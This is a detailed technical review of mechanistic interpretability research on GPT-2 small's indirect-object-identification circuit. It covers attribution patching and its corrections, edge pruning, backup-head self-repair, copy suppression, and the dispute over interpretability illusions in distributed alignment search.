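On average across three tasks, including IOI, EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did. On IOI, only six edges outside the reference circuit scored above 0.25 in absolute value. However, when Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes Python documentation, they found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). Running ACDC on the edges EAP selected improved the result on that task.

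Syed and colleagues also grouped the IOI scores by the class of the sending head. Edges from name movers mostly had negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference. Edges from negative name movers mostly had positive scores, and scores for edges from S-inhibition heads were centred on zero.

The plot pools edges with different destinations, so this is not clear evidence against the pathway. Corrupting an S-inhibition head's edge to a name mover's query should lower the logit difference, while corrupting its edge to a negative name mover's query may raise it. Head 8.6 has 113 outgoing edges in the full graph, and only three end in name mover queries, so the pooled scores could centre on zero even if the scores for those three were large. The scores could also be small for a reason unrelated to the edges' importance.

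### Why gradients can miss query edges

A change in a query affects the logits only through the attention softmax. If a name mover attends only to IO and S, and g is the gap between their scores, then

attention to IO = a = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)), with slope a(1 − a)

At a gap of 4, attention to IO is 0.982 and the slope is only 0.018. If a patch reverses the gap from 4 to −4, a linear estimate multiplies the slope by the change of −8 and gives −0.14. Attention actually falls from 0.982 to 0.018, a change of −0.96, so the estimate captures about 15% of the effect. The percentage is the same if the patch only removes the gap. The estimate is too small because the softmax is saturated. The head already attends almost entirely to IO, so a small change in its query makes almost no difference, though a large one would make it attend to the other name.

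The problem is milder at smaller gaps. At a gap of 1, the linear estimate of a reversal is −0.39 and the true change is −0.46. Wang and colleagues measured a mean attention weight of 0.59 from name movers to IO, so extreme saturation is probably not typical, although many individual cases could still be saturated.

Better estimates of single edges would solve only part of the problem. In the earlier example with four equal heads, corrupting one edge lowers the gap from 4 to 3. This changes attention by −0.029, compared with a linear estimate of −0.018, while corrupting all four edges together changes it by −0.48. Even exact patching therefore makes each edge look minor if it tests the edges separately.

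### Integrated gradients and the query correction

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed flat gradients by measuring them at several points between the corrupted and clean prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a prediction. It blends the two prompts' embeddings, the vectors that represent their tokens at the start of the model, and averages the gradients:

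score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ ∂L/∂x_v, measured at blends k/m for k = 1, …, m

A blend of 1/5 is one fifth of the way from the corrupted embeddings to the clean ones. Hanna and colleagues used m = 5. In the two-name example, if the gap moves evenly from −4 to 4, the five slopes average 0.120 and the estimate is −0.96, very close to the true change. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because a blended prompt has a non-zero gradient.

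EAP-IG brought little benefit over EAP on IOI. Hanna and colleagues measured faithfulness on a scale set by the full model's logit difference, with 0 for its value on corrupted prompts (0.03) and 1 for its value on clean ones (3.80). Circuits from both methods levelled off near 0.6, a logit difference of about 2.3. Circuits built from exact patching scores soon passed 0.8, or about 3.0, but only when the measure was logit difference rather than KL divergence. EAP and EAP-IG also recovered the edges of the 2022 circuit about equally well. This suggests that either saturation along the path between the prompts isn't the main source of error on this task, or blending embeddings doesn't correct it. Blending could fail because the gap inside a name mover need not change evenly as the embeddings do. On several other tasks, EAP-IG produced more faithful circuits than EAP.

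Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) took a more direct approach in *AtP*, with a method they call AtP*. They recompute the softmax exactly and use gradients only for what follows it. For a query, they combine the corrupted query with the clean keys to get the attention weights A_patched, and then calculate

score(query) = (A_patched − A_clean) · ∂L/∂A

where ∂L/∂A is the rate at which the measure responds to each attention weight. In the two-name example, the first factor contains the true change of −0.96. If the name mover adds 4 to a name's logit at full attention, the estimated change in the logit difference is −7.7, compared with −1.1 for the linear method. A similar correction handles keys. Correcting every query and key in the model costs less than two forward passes.

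AtP* also addresses cancellation, in which a head's effects by different routes can nearly offset each other, so that a small error in estimating one of them makes the total look negligible. This might happen with an S-inhibition head if it helps IO through the name movers and hurts it through the negative name movers. Kramár and colleagues repeat the estimate with the gradient blocked at one layer at a time, then average the absolute values. This mostly helps with individual prompts, since the cancellation tends to vary between prompts.

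Kramár and colleagues tested AtP* on Pythia models, a family of open language models, of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used one IOI prompt pair and a set of 120 pairs built from six names. The query and key correction greatly reduced the number of important nodes that the estimate missed. These tests scored nodes, including whole queries, rather than the edges that enter them. A high score for the query of head 9.9 would show that the query matters, but not that head 8.6 supplies what matters in it. Scoring edges would require recomputing the attention weights separately for each sender. That would take little compute for the 12 edges of the pathway, but it would only partly answer the question AtP* was built for, which is where to look.

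### Second-order corrections

Zhang and Wang (2026) proposed a more general remedy in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. If patching changes an activation by δ, the true effect is

effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching keeps only the first term. Zhang and Wang add the second, at roughly three times the cost of one backward pass. They also divide the size of the second term by that of the first to get a reliability score. A value far below 1 suggests that the linear estimate is sound, and a value near or above 1 flags it for correction. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and apply the correction at each.

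In the two-name example, the reliability score for a reversed gap is 3.9, so the method would flag the edge. The corrections compare as follows:

| Method | Estimated change in attention to IO |
|---|---|
| Linear estimate, as in EAP | −0.14 |
| Second-order estimate, one step | −0.69 |
| Second-order estimate, five steps | −0.98 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.96 |
| Recomputed softmax, as in AtP* | −0.96 |
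| True change | −0.96 |

In a real model, the change in attention also passes through later layers. Zhang and Wang argue that this downstream response causes most of the error in attribution patching, and that local fixes such as AtP* therefore fall short. Across three model families, they found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

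That experiment only partly counts against AtP*. It used the curvature of an MLP neuron's activation function, whereas AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses no curvature estimate. For a query edge into a saturated name mover, the softmax could well be the largest source of error. The criticism does apply to the steps AtP* still treats as linear, such as the response of later heads.

The multi-step correction reduced error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. Zhang and Wang also report better recovery of the IOI circuit's heads. They score components one at a time, so the improvement does not show which inputs those components act through.

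### Edge pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, searched for all the edges of a circuit at once. They gave every edge a mask between 0 and 1. A receiver's input is then

input = Σ [ mask × clean output + (1 − mask) × corrupted output ]

with the sum running over all earlier components. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the circuit's predictions close to the model's while a penalty pushes most masks towards 0. At the end, the method rounds each mask to 0 or 1. Because the masks change together, the search can in principle detect that two edges are jointly necessary even if neither matters much alone.

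The advantage was clearest when the prompts varied. With a single IOI template, ACDC and EAP did about as well as edge pruning in small reductions of the graph. On a set with 30 templates, the methods diverged sharply. These results come from 200 training prompts, with each method removing 96.6% of edges:

| Method | KL divergence from the model | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
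| Edge pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69. So at this circuit size, ACDC's success with one template did not extend to a broader version of the task.

Bhaskar and colleagues used edge pruning to find IOI circuits, but did not report whether those circuits included the 12 edges. They compared their IOI circuits with the 2022 circuit only by head, and drew diagrams only for two other tasks because the IOI circuits had too many edges to plot. They ran the search from 12 random starting points. All 12 circuits were similarly faithful, but any two shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. If two circuits were the same size, about a fifth to a third of each one's edges were absent from the other. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some edges are vital and others redundant. It would be useful to know whether all 12 runs kept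 the S-inhibition edges.

### Why overlap with the 2022 circuit is a weak yardstick

Conmy and colleagues built the reference circuit by connecting every member of one class of heads to every member of the next, wherever the 2022 diagram joins the two classes, rather than from edges that Wang and colleagues had tested individually. They also added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs, which the 2022 study left unexplained. Bhaskar and colleagues left the MLPs out of their comparisons, as did Hanna and colleagues. A method's score therefore depends partly on how researchers fill the gaps in the original account. The 1,041-edge reference also reproduces the model imperfectly, with a logit difference of 3.24 against the model's 4.11. Which edges matter also depends on the type of ablation.

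High overlap does not guarantee a working circuit either. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the 2022 circuit's nodes. Its faithfulness was 0%, meaning it did no better than the full model does on corrupted prompts. On another task, they traced a similar failure to one missing edge, from the input to the first MLP. The first MLP is also essential for IOI, so a similar omission could explain the failure there, but they did not establish this.

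Measuring overlap is also circular for the S-inhibition pathway, because agreement with the 2022 account is treated as success and disagreement as error. It therefore cannot show that the account is wrong. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that circuits found by people are imperfect standards, and Hanna and colleagues recommend measuring faithfulness instead. This avoids the circularity, but many different circuits may be faithful.

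### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must predict D. They kept the task fixed but varied how common the tokens were in the training data. They ran ACDC three times for each combination of five Pythia models and five token sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control), which produced 75 circuits.

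Circuits from different bands had different edges, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. The models still seem to copy rare and common tokens in similar ways, because edges found only in one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands did not disrupt the computation. Even repeated searches within one band returned different edges that did the same job.

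To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to follow either of two rules depending on a cue. The tests found the difference in six models where direct ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components. The main result is still limited because the tests could miss very small effects and did not distinguish token positions, and because it concerns copying rather than IOI. But copying of this kind relies on induction heads, which are also part of the IOI circuit, and the variation between circuits resembles what Bhaskar and colleagues found on IOI itself. If one search keeps the edge from 8.6 to 9.9 and another keeps the edge from 7.9 instead, both could be describing the same signal.

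Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a problem in how researchers evaluate circuits. Many evaluations keep all the outgoing edges of any component that sends at least one selected edge, which raised apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected edges. On IOI, a circuit could therefore seem to work even if the search had left out query composition. For example, if a search selected an edge from 8.6 to an MLP but dropped the edge from 8.6 to the query of 9.9, the evaluation would restore the dropped edge and let the signal through.

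### AI agents and the published answer

A search identifies edges but not their functions, so a person still has to interpret them. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do this. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, received the components of a known circuit and 20 prompts for the task. It could examine attention patterns, convert internal activations to vocabulary predictions, and run activation patching on prompts of its own design. It formed and tested hypotheses about each component before settling on a description. One of the six tasks was IOI in GPT-2 small, for which the agent received 18 heads from six published classes.

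A second model, GPT-5, judged whether the descriptions matched those of the human researchers. The agent seemed competitive with human analysis. It could design its own experiments, but this brought no consistent benefit, and overall it did no better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and wrote its descriptions in one pass.

Haklay and colleagues found that the underlying model had apparently memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks, and could guess others from superficial cues. An agent that labels head 8.6 an S-inhibition head may therefore be repeating the 2022 paper, in which case its agreement with the published roles would add no new evidence about the name movers' queries. This risk is particularly high for IOI because researchers have discussed the circuit so widely.

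The published roles can also be wrong. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head, but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary text samples and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The agent would have lost marks for a reasonable doubt if it had been graded against the published label.

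As a partial remedy, they propose testing whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another in the model, which requires no published answer. Another option is to give an agent a version of GPT-2 small trained from a different random seed, like those He and colleagues studied. Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so the agent could not rely on memory that head 8.6 writes the signal and head 9.9 reads it. It would have to find the corresponding heads by experiment.

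## How later heads compensate when name movers are removed

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, GPT-2 small's logit difference on the task fell by only 5%, even though these heads are the last step of the pathway. The researchers then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the logits, using the ablated model, and found that other heads now supplied most of the preference for IO. The eight backup name movers are the heads with an effect above 2% that belonged to no other class. The negative name movers also reduced the preference for IO less than before, and the effect of 10.7 became positive.

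Compensation by later heads complicates any test of the S-inhibition pathway that measures only the logits. Suppose a patch removes the S-inhibition signal from the name movers' queries. The name movers then copy Mary less and John more, but later heads offset part of that change. A small drop in the logit difference could mean that the signal has little effect on the name movers, or that it has a large effect that later heads offset. The 2022 path-patching results have this ambiguity because the method's last run recomputes everything downstream of the patched query.

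Heads other than the name movers may also use the S-inhibition signal. If the backup heads use it to distinguish Mary from John, it still affects the model's answer after the name movers are removed. The 5% figure would then reflect the number of heads that use the signal rather than its importance.

### Which heads change

The eight backup heads behave differently from one another in the undamaged model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 already behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to IO and S1 and copy both names, 11.2 attends more to S1, and 9.7 attends to S2. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by how much they contributed after the knockout, not by how much their contribution had grown. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 cannot respond to the loss of the name movers, because they run in parallel with name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and before name mover 10.0.

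In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured the growth directly on 1,000 prompt pairs. They compared the effect of ablating each head in the normal model with the effect of ablating it after the name movers were removed. For heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10, the effect changed by at most 0.02. Head 10.2 became more helpful, with its effect rising from 0.05 to 0.31. The largest changes were in heads that had been hurting performance. Head 11.2 went from −0.36 to 0.24, and head 10.7 from −1.25 to 0.27. Much of the apparent takeover therefore comes from heads that stop opposing IO.

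The effect of ablating the 118 heads outside the 2022 circuit also depends on whether the circuit is intact. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed.

Measurements in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) suggest how much damage the compensation hides. On the paper's prompts, removing the name movers cut the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, a drop of 0.28, while the backup heads' combined direct contribution to it rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Without that rise of 1.11, and with nothing else changing in response, the drop would have been about 1.4, five times as large.

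To check whether the backups are responsible for the repair, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backup heads at their normal outputs. This caused a further drop of 0.57. They also ranked all heads by how much the effect of ablating each one grew after the name movers were removed. Most of the published backups ranked near the top, but freezing the top eight heads in this ranking caused a drop of 0.90. The 2022 list therefore seems to miss some heads that matter for repair.

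### The hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which could encourage it to develop backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2 small.

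The researchers used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. They replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. Before and after each replacement, they measured every layer's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the logit of the model's top token without passing through later components.

"The Hydra Effect" is named for its finding that ablating an attention layer often makes a later attention layer raise the top token more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally push the top token down, also pushed it down less. For ablations at middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance between attention and MLP compensation shifted with depth, and after ablation of layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the MLPs. At that layer, a straight line relating the lost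 direct effect to the compensation explained 92% of the variance.

McGrath and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can make an ablation seem to do little. A later component might be inactive until an earlier one is removed, and then take over its function. Or the later component might always cancel part of the earlier one's output, so that removing the earlier one also removes the cancellation. For example, if a head adds 1 to a logit and a later component always cancels 70% of that, ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. The other 0.7 looks like repair, although no component has taken over the head's function. A single ablation cannot distinguish the two mechanisms.

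### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 is the best-understood example of a head that routinely opposes earlier layers' predictions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found in *Copy Suppression* that when earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, it lowers the logit for a second "love". Ablating everything the head does except this preserved 76.9% of its effect on ordinary web text.

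In an IOI prompt, the name movers predict Mary, so 10.7 attends to Mary and pushes her logit down. Without the name movers it has less to suppress. To estimate how much of the repair this explains, McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and recorded each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). The share of the repair due to head c is

share(c) = (y_c − x_c) / Σ (y_i − x_i)

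with the sum running over all the later heads. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39%.

Copy suppression probably also explains part of the gap between two measurements of name mover 9.9's effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing its output in a normal run lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while inserting its normal output into a run on an ABC prompt raised it by 2.58. The ABC prompt does not contain Mary, so head 10.7 has no earlier Mary to attend to and cannot cancel what 9.9 adds.

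The negative heads do not seem to read the S-inhibition signal independently of the name movers. McDougall and colleagues replaced only what the negative heads receive from the name movers, leaving the S-inhibition heads' own output in place. The gap between the negative heads' attention to IO and to S1 then shrank to 0.08 for 10.7 and 0.0006 for 11.10. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the harm done by both negative heads. Given the first result, 8.6 probably steers the name movers, and the negative heads then react to what the name movers copy.

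The backup heads, by contrast, attend less to a name that the name movers have copied, as an analysis of the model's weights over 141 names showed. They therefore attend more to Mary when the name movers are removed. Exactly what they detect is unclear. Most backup heads changed little when McDougall and colleagues removed the part of the name movers' output that points towards Mary's logit.

Some evidence suggests that the backup heads use the same information as the name movers. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backup heads began to copy names. That stream contains the S-inhibition signal but also everything else the earlier layers wrote, so the experiment does not show which part the backups use.

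### Layer normalisation and other sources

Some compensation involves no later head or MLP. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, which makes the factor smaller and amplifies everything that remains. If S′ is the new factor and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with nothing else downstream,

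change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

In an invented example, the original logit is 10, the ablation removes a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda looked for this kind of compensation in several model families, running the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models on a million tokens of ordinary text. They roughly estimated that rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that head matters most. They also found small sets of MLP neurons that normally counteract a head and do so less when it is removed, although which neurons did this varied from prompt to prompt. The repair was incomplete on average and very noisy, sometimes exceeding the effect that was lost.

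The 30% figure probably overstates the role of rescaling in IOI, because it applies to the logit of one token, whereas IOI studies measure the difference between two tokens' logits. If the head in the example above instead added 0.5 to a logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% change would offset only 0.06 of the 0.5 lost. Gong and colleagues tested this on IOI by freezing the normalisation factors, and the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth.

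### Swapping the name movers by degrees

If a later head is a spare that switches on, its contribution should stay flat until the name movers weaken past some point and then rise. A head that always opposes them should change in proportion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tested this by varying the strength of the intervention. They paired each IOI prompt with a copy in which the two names were exchanged, then replaced the outputs of 9.6 and 9.9 with a blend:

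output(λ) = (1 + λ)/2 × normal output + (1 − λ)/2 × output on the partner prompt

At λ = 1 the heads work normally, at 0 they favour neither name, and at −1 they favour the wrong one at full strength. The researchers used 300 prompt pairs at each strength. They measured a later head's contribution as the fall in the logit difference when its output, too, came from the partner prompt, and fitted a line:

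contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ is the coupling coefficient. When it is negative, the head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal weakens. For head 10.7, γ is −0.886, so the head's contribution rises by about 0.89 when the name movers go from normal to neutral, and by 1.77 with a full swap.

The account predicts that heads in layers 10 and 11 can have a slope, while heads in earlier layers, which the swap cannot reach, should have none. Seven of the ten later heads followed a straight line with a slope distinguishable from zero, and all seven slopes were negative. No head in layer 9 or earlier met the same test. The results also agree fairly well with the ablations by Vaidyanathan and colleagues:

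| Head | Class in 2022 | Change in effect after ablating the name movers (Vaidyanathan and colleagues) | γ (Ahmad and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative | +1.52 | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | backup | +0.60 | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | backup | +0.26 | −0.084 |
| 10.6 | backup | +0.10 | −0.012 (not significant) |
| 11.9 | backup | +0.07 | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | backup | at most 0.02 either way | −0.018 |
| 10.1 | backup | at most 0.02 either way | −0.004 (not significant) |

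The other two heads that fit are 10.0, itself a name mover, and 11.6, which is not on the 2022 list. The remaining negative head, 11.10, had a curved response. It seems to read the name movers largely through 10.7, because when Ahmad and colleagues swapped 10.7 along with 9.6 and 9.9, the curve became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. When 10.7 was not swapped, its own response kept most of the change from reaching 11.10.

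The coupling appears to act through queries, like the S-inhibition pathway. Across the ten heads, the size of γ correlated at 0.82 with how well the name movers' output aligns with a head's query weights. Alignment with the key and value weights showed no such relationship.

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is an offset that later heads always apply to the name movers' output. The later heads' output still changes with the name movers' output, but by a rule that was in place before the ablation. The evidence is strong for 10.7, where it matches copy suppression. It is weaker for the backup heads, because their slopes are small and the intermediate strengths held out to check the fit show that the response is smooth but not that it is linear. The swap also never removes the name movers' output. At λ = 0 their output is a blend of the two cases, and at −1 they copy John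 at full strength, so the experiment might miss a head that takes over only when nothing has copied a name. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers progressively, and the backups' response grew with each removal, which suggests a gradual change rather than a single switch.

### What to hold fixed

The attention of heads 9.6 and 9.9 is the most reliable measure of the edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. These heads compute their attention before layers 10 and 11 run, so later compensation cannot mask a change in it. When Wang and colleagues patched this edge, attention shifted from IO to S1 and the logit difference fell. Unlike the attention shift, the fall in logit difference may understate the edge's effect because later heads can compensate for it.

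To measure how the edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers affects the answer, a tester should patch the queries of all three name movers together and keep the S-inhibition heads' normal output on every other route. One run should freeze the other heads in layers 10 and 11, the MLPs from layer 9 onwards and the final normalisation factor at their normal values. This gives the edge's effect before compensation. A second run should let those components recompute, which gives the net effect. The difference between the two runs is the compensation. The frozen run cannot replace the second because it is artificial, with head 10.7 still suppressing Mary as if the name movers were copying her name.

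The choice of replacement values also matters. Rushing and Nanda advise against zero ablation, which disturbs the normalisation factor most. Even mean ablation varies in strength from prompt to prompt. Ahmad and colleagues found that for head 9.6, its effect was close to neutral on average but fell outside the range between normal and fully swapped on 40% of pairs.

Testing whether the backup heads read the S-inhibition signal requires a separate experiment with the opposite arrangement, which means ablating the name movers first, keeping them ablated, and then patching the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the backup heads' queries.

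## A misleading direction in an MLP layer and the dispute about it

The experiments described so far replaced whole activations, such as a head's entire output. But the S-inhibition heads write both a position signal and a token signal into the same vector. To find out where the position signal travels, researchers have tried to patch only the part of an activation that holds it. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this approach can give misleading results. They found a direction in MLP layer 8 that seems to carry the position signal to the name movers, even though patching the whole layer has little effect on the model's answer.

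All four S-inhibition heads write to the residual stream before this MLP runs, and all three name movers read from the stream afterwards. If the MLP relayed the signal, the S-inhibition heads would influence the name movers partly through a step that the 2022 circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues' path patching could not rule this out, because it counts routes through MLPs as direct.

### Patching a single direction

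A direction in a space of activations is a vector v of length 1. The dot product of v with an activation, written p, measures how far the activation extends in that direction. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along v, a researcher runs the model on B and changes the activation to

patched activation = activation on B + (p_A − p_B) v

The activation now matches its value on prompt A along v and its value on prompt B in every direction perpendicular to v. Patching a subspace of several dimensions repeats this replacement along each of a set of perpendicular vectors that span it.

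The position signal is a natural candidate for a single direction because it needs only two values, one for prompts where S1 is the first name and one for prompts where it is the second. Makelov and colleagues patched between pairs of prompts that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with "John and Mary" at the start. The right answer to both is Mary. A successful patch of the position signal from the second prompt into the first should make the name movers avoid the first name, Mary, so that the model wrongly answers John.

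### How DAS finds a direction

Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023 to find such directions by training. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the intervention as a rotation, a swap and a rotation back. One training step works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts and rotate the two activations into a new set of axes.
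2. Replace the first k coordinates of B's activation with those of A's.
3. Rotate the result back and let the model finish its run on B.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to bring the output closer to what the hypothesised variable implies.

The model's weights stay fixed, and the researcher chooses k. With k = 1, the swap is equivalent to patching along a single direction. The version in *MIB* saves computation by learning only the k vectors rather than the full rotation. It trains them with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the implied answer. Makelov and colleagues instead maximised the logit difference between the implied name and the other one.

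They trained on several hundred pairs of prompts. Half of the pairs used the same names in both prompts, and the other half used four different names. The test prompts had names, places, objects and a sentence template that did not appear in training, so a direction could not succeed just by fitting particular words.

The training objective depends only on the model's output, so it does not favour a direction that the model normally uses over one that has an effect only when someone patches it.

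### Disconnected and dormant parts

For a patch along v to change the output in the intended way, two conditions must hold. The two prompts must differ along v, since otherwise p_A − p_B is zero. And a change along v must be able to affect the output. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that v can meet these conditions with two unrelated parts:

v = (disconnected part + dormant part) / √2

The disconnected part varies with the feature but does not affect later components. The dormant part can affect the output, but it normally has nearly the same value on every prompt. Patching along either part alone therefore does not change the output. Patching along their sum makes the variation in the disconnected part change the dormant part. If the weights of the two parts are cos α and sin α, this change is proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest when the weights are equal.

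A network with three hidden units shows how this works. For an input x, the units have the values

h = (x, 0, x)

and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit is disconnected because the output ignores it. The second is dormant because it is always zero, although a change in it would affect the output. The third carries the input to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1. Along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the source activation has a value of 3.54 and the target activation a value of 0.71. The difference, 2.83, multiplied by the direction adds (2, 2, 0) to the hidden units.

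| What the patch replaces | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| first and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch has the same effect on the output as replacing the third unit, but leaves that unit at 1. The new output comes from the second unit, which is zero on every natural input. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion because a researcher who saw only the output would conclude that (1, 1, 0)/√2 carries the input through the network.

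### The direction in MLP layer 8

An MLP layer of GPT-2 small can contain both parts. It takes the 768 numbers of the residual stream, computes 3,072 hidden values, and multiplies them by an output matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds back. Because the output has only 768 dimensions, at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions cannot affect it. These dimensions form the nullspace of the output matrix, and the remaining ones form its row space.

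Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on the hidden values of MLP layer 8 at END, and measured the result in two ways. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is the share of the original logit difference that a patch removes:

FLDD = 1 − (logit difference after the patch) / (original logit difference)

A negative FLDD means the patch strengthens the model's preference for the right name, 0% means no change, 100% means the model no longer prefers either name, and anything above 100% means the preference reverses. The researchers calculated FLDD for each prompt and then averaged the results. Interchange accuracy is the share of patched runs in which the model gives the answer implied by the hypothesised variable, here the repeated name.

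They also split the DAS direction into its parts in the nullspace and the row space, which had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, and patched each part alone.

| Patch in MLP layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| whole hidden layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| its row-space part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| its nullspace part only | 0% | 0.0% |

Patching along the DAS direction removes almost half of the logit difference. Patching without the direction's disconnected part removes much less, and swapping the entire hidden layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. The researchers also measured the layer's output along the residual-stream direction that most affects the name movers' attention. Normally this output hardly depends on the order of the names, but after the patch it depends strongly on the order, with the sign reversed. The patch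 thus seems to make the MLP write a false position signal, which enters the name movers' queries just as a signal from the S-inhibition heads would.

A single direction might be misleading if the MLP stores position in a larger subspace, so Makelov and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 dimensions. FLDD rose to 62% and interchange accuracy to 13%. They then split each of the 100 vectors into its nullspace (disconnected) and row-space (dormant) parts and patched all 200 dimensions. This gives both parts the values they have on the source prompt, so variation in the disconnected part can no longer move the dormant part. FLDD fell to 17% and interchange accuracy to 2%. The larger subspace therefore relied on the same combination of disconnected and dormant parts as the single direction.

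### A layer with random weights

To test whether the effect depends on anything MLP layer 8 has learned, Makelov and colleagues built a second MLP with random weights, scaled so that its outputs were about as large as the real layer's. They describe this as replacing the weights, but they kept the real layer in place to avoid disrupting the model. They trained DAS on the random layer's hidden values and added the difference between that layer's patched and unpatched outputs to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found reduced the logit difference even more than the one in the trained layer.

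An untrained layer cannot have learned to process the position signal, but it can still contain a suitable direction because it has two properties. Its hidden values keep some of the signal already present in the residual stream, and its output matrix can write in almost any direction of that stream, including the one the name movers read. Finding such a direction in an MLP is therefore weak evidence that the MLP plays a part in the task. The experiment doesn't rule out a role for the trained layer, since a layer that did relay the signal would also have both properties.

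Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating components. As evidence, they found that the output matrices have full rank, and that in every layer but the first, the hidden values roughly preserve the geometry of the layer's input even after projection onto the output matrix's nullspace.

### The true direction under the same test

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agreed that such directions are common but rejected the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about how networks distribute information across units. Geiger also joined Makelov and colleagues as a co-author for the version of their paper that appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024, so the dispute is mainly about how to interpret the results.

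The reply's main argument applies the row-space test to the three-unit network, where everyone agrees that the third unit carries the input. The vector for that unit, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a part that cannot affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that can, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Replacing the third unit moves the output from 1 to 5, but patching with the second part alone moves it only to 1.8. The true direction keeps only 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion by this test. Replacing a single unit is also ordinary activation patching, so the problem would not be specific to DAS.

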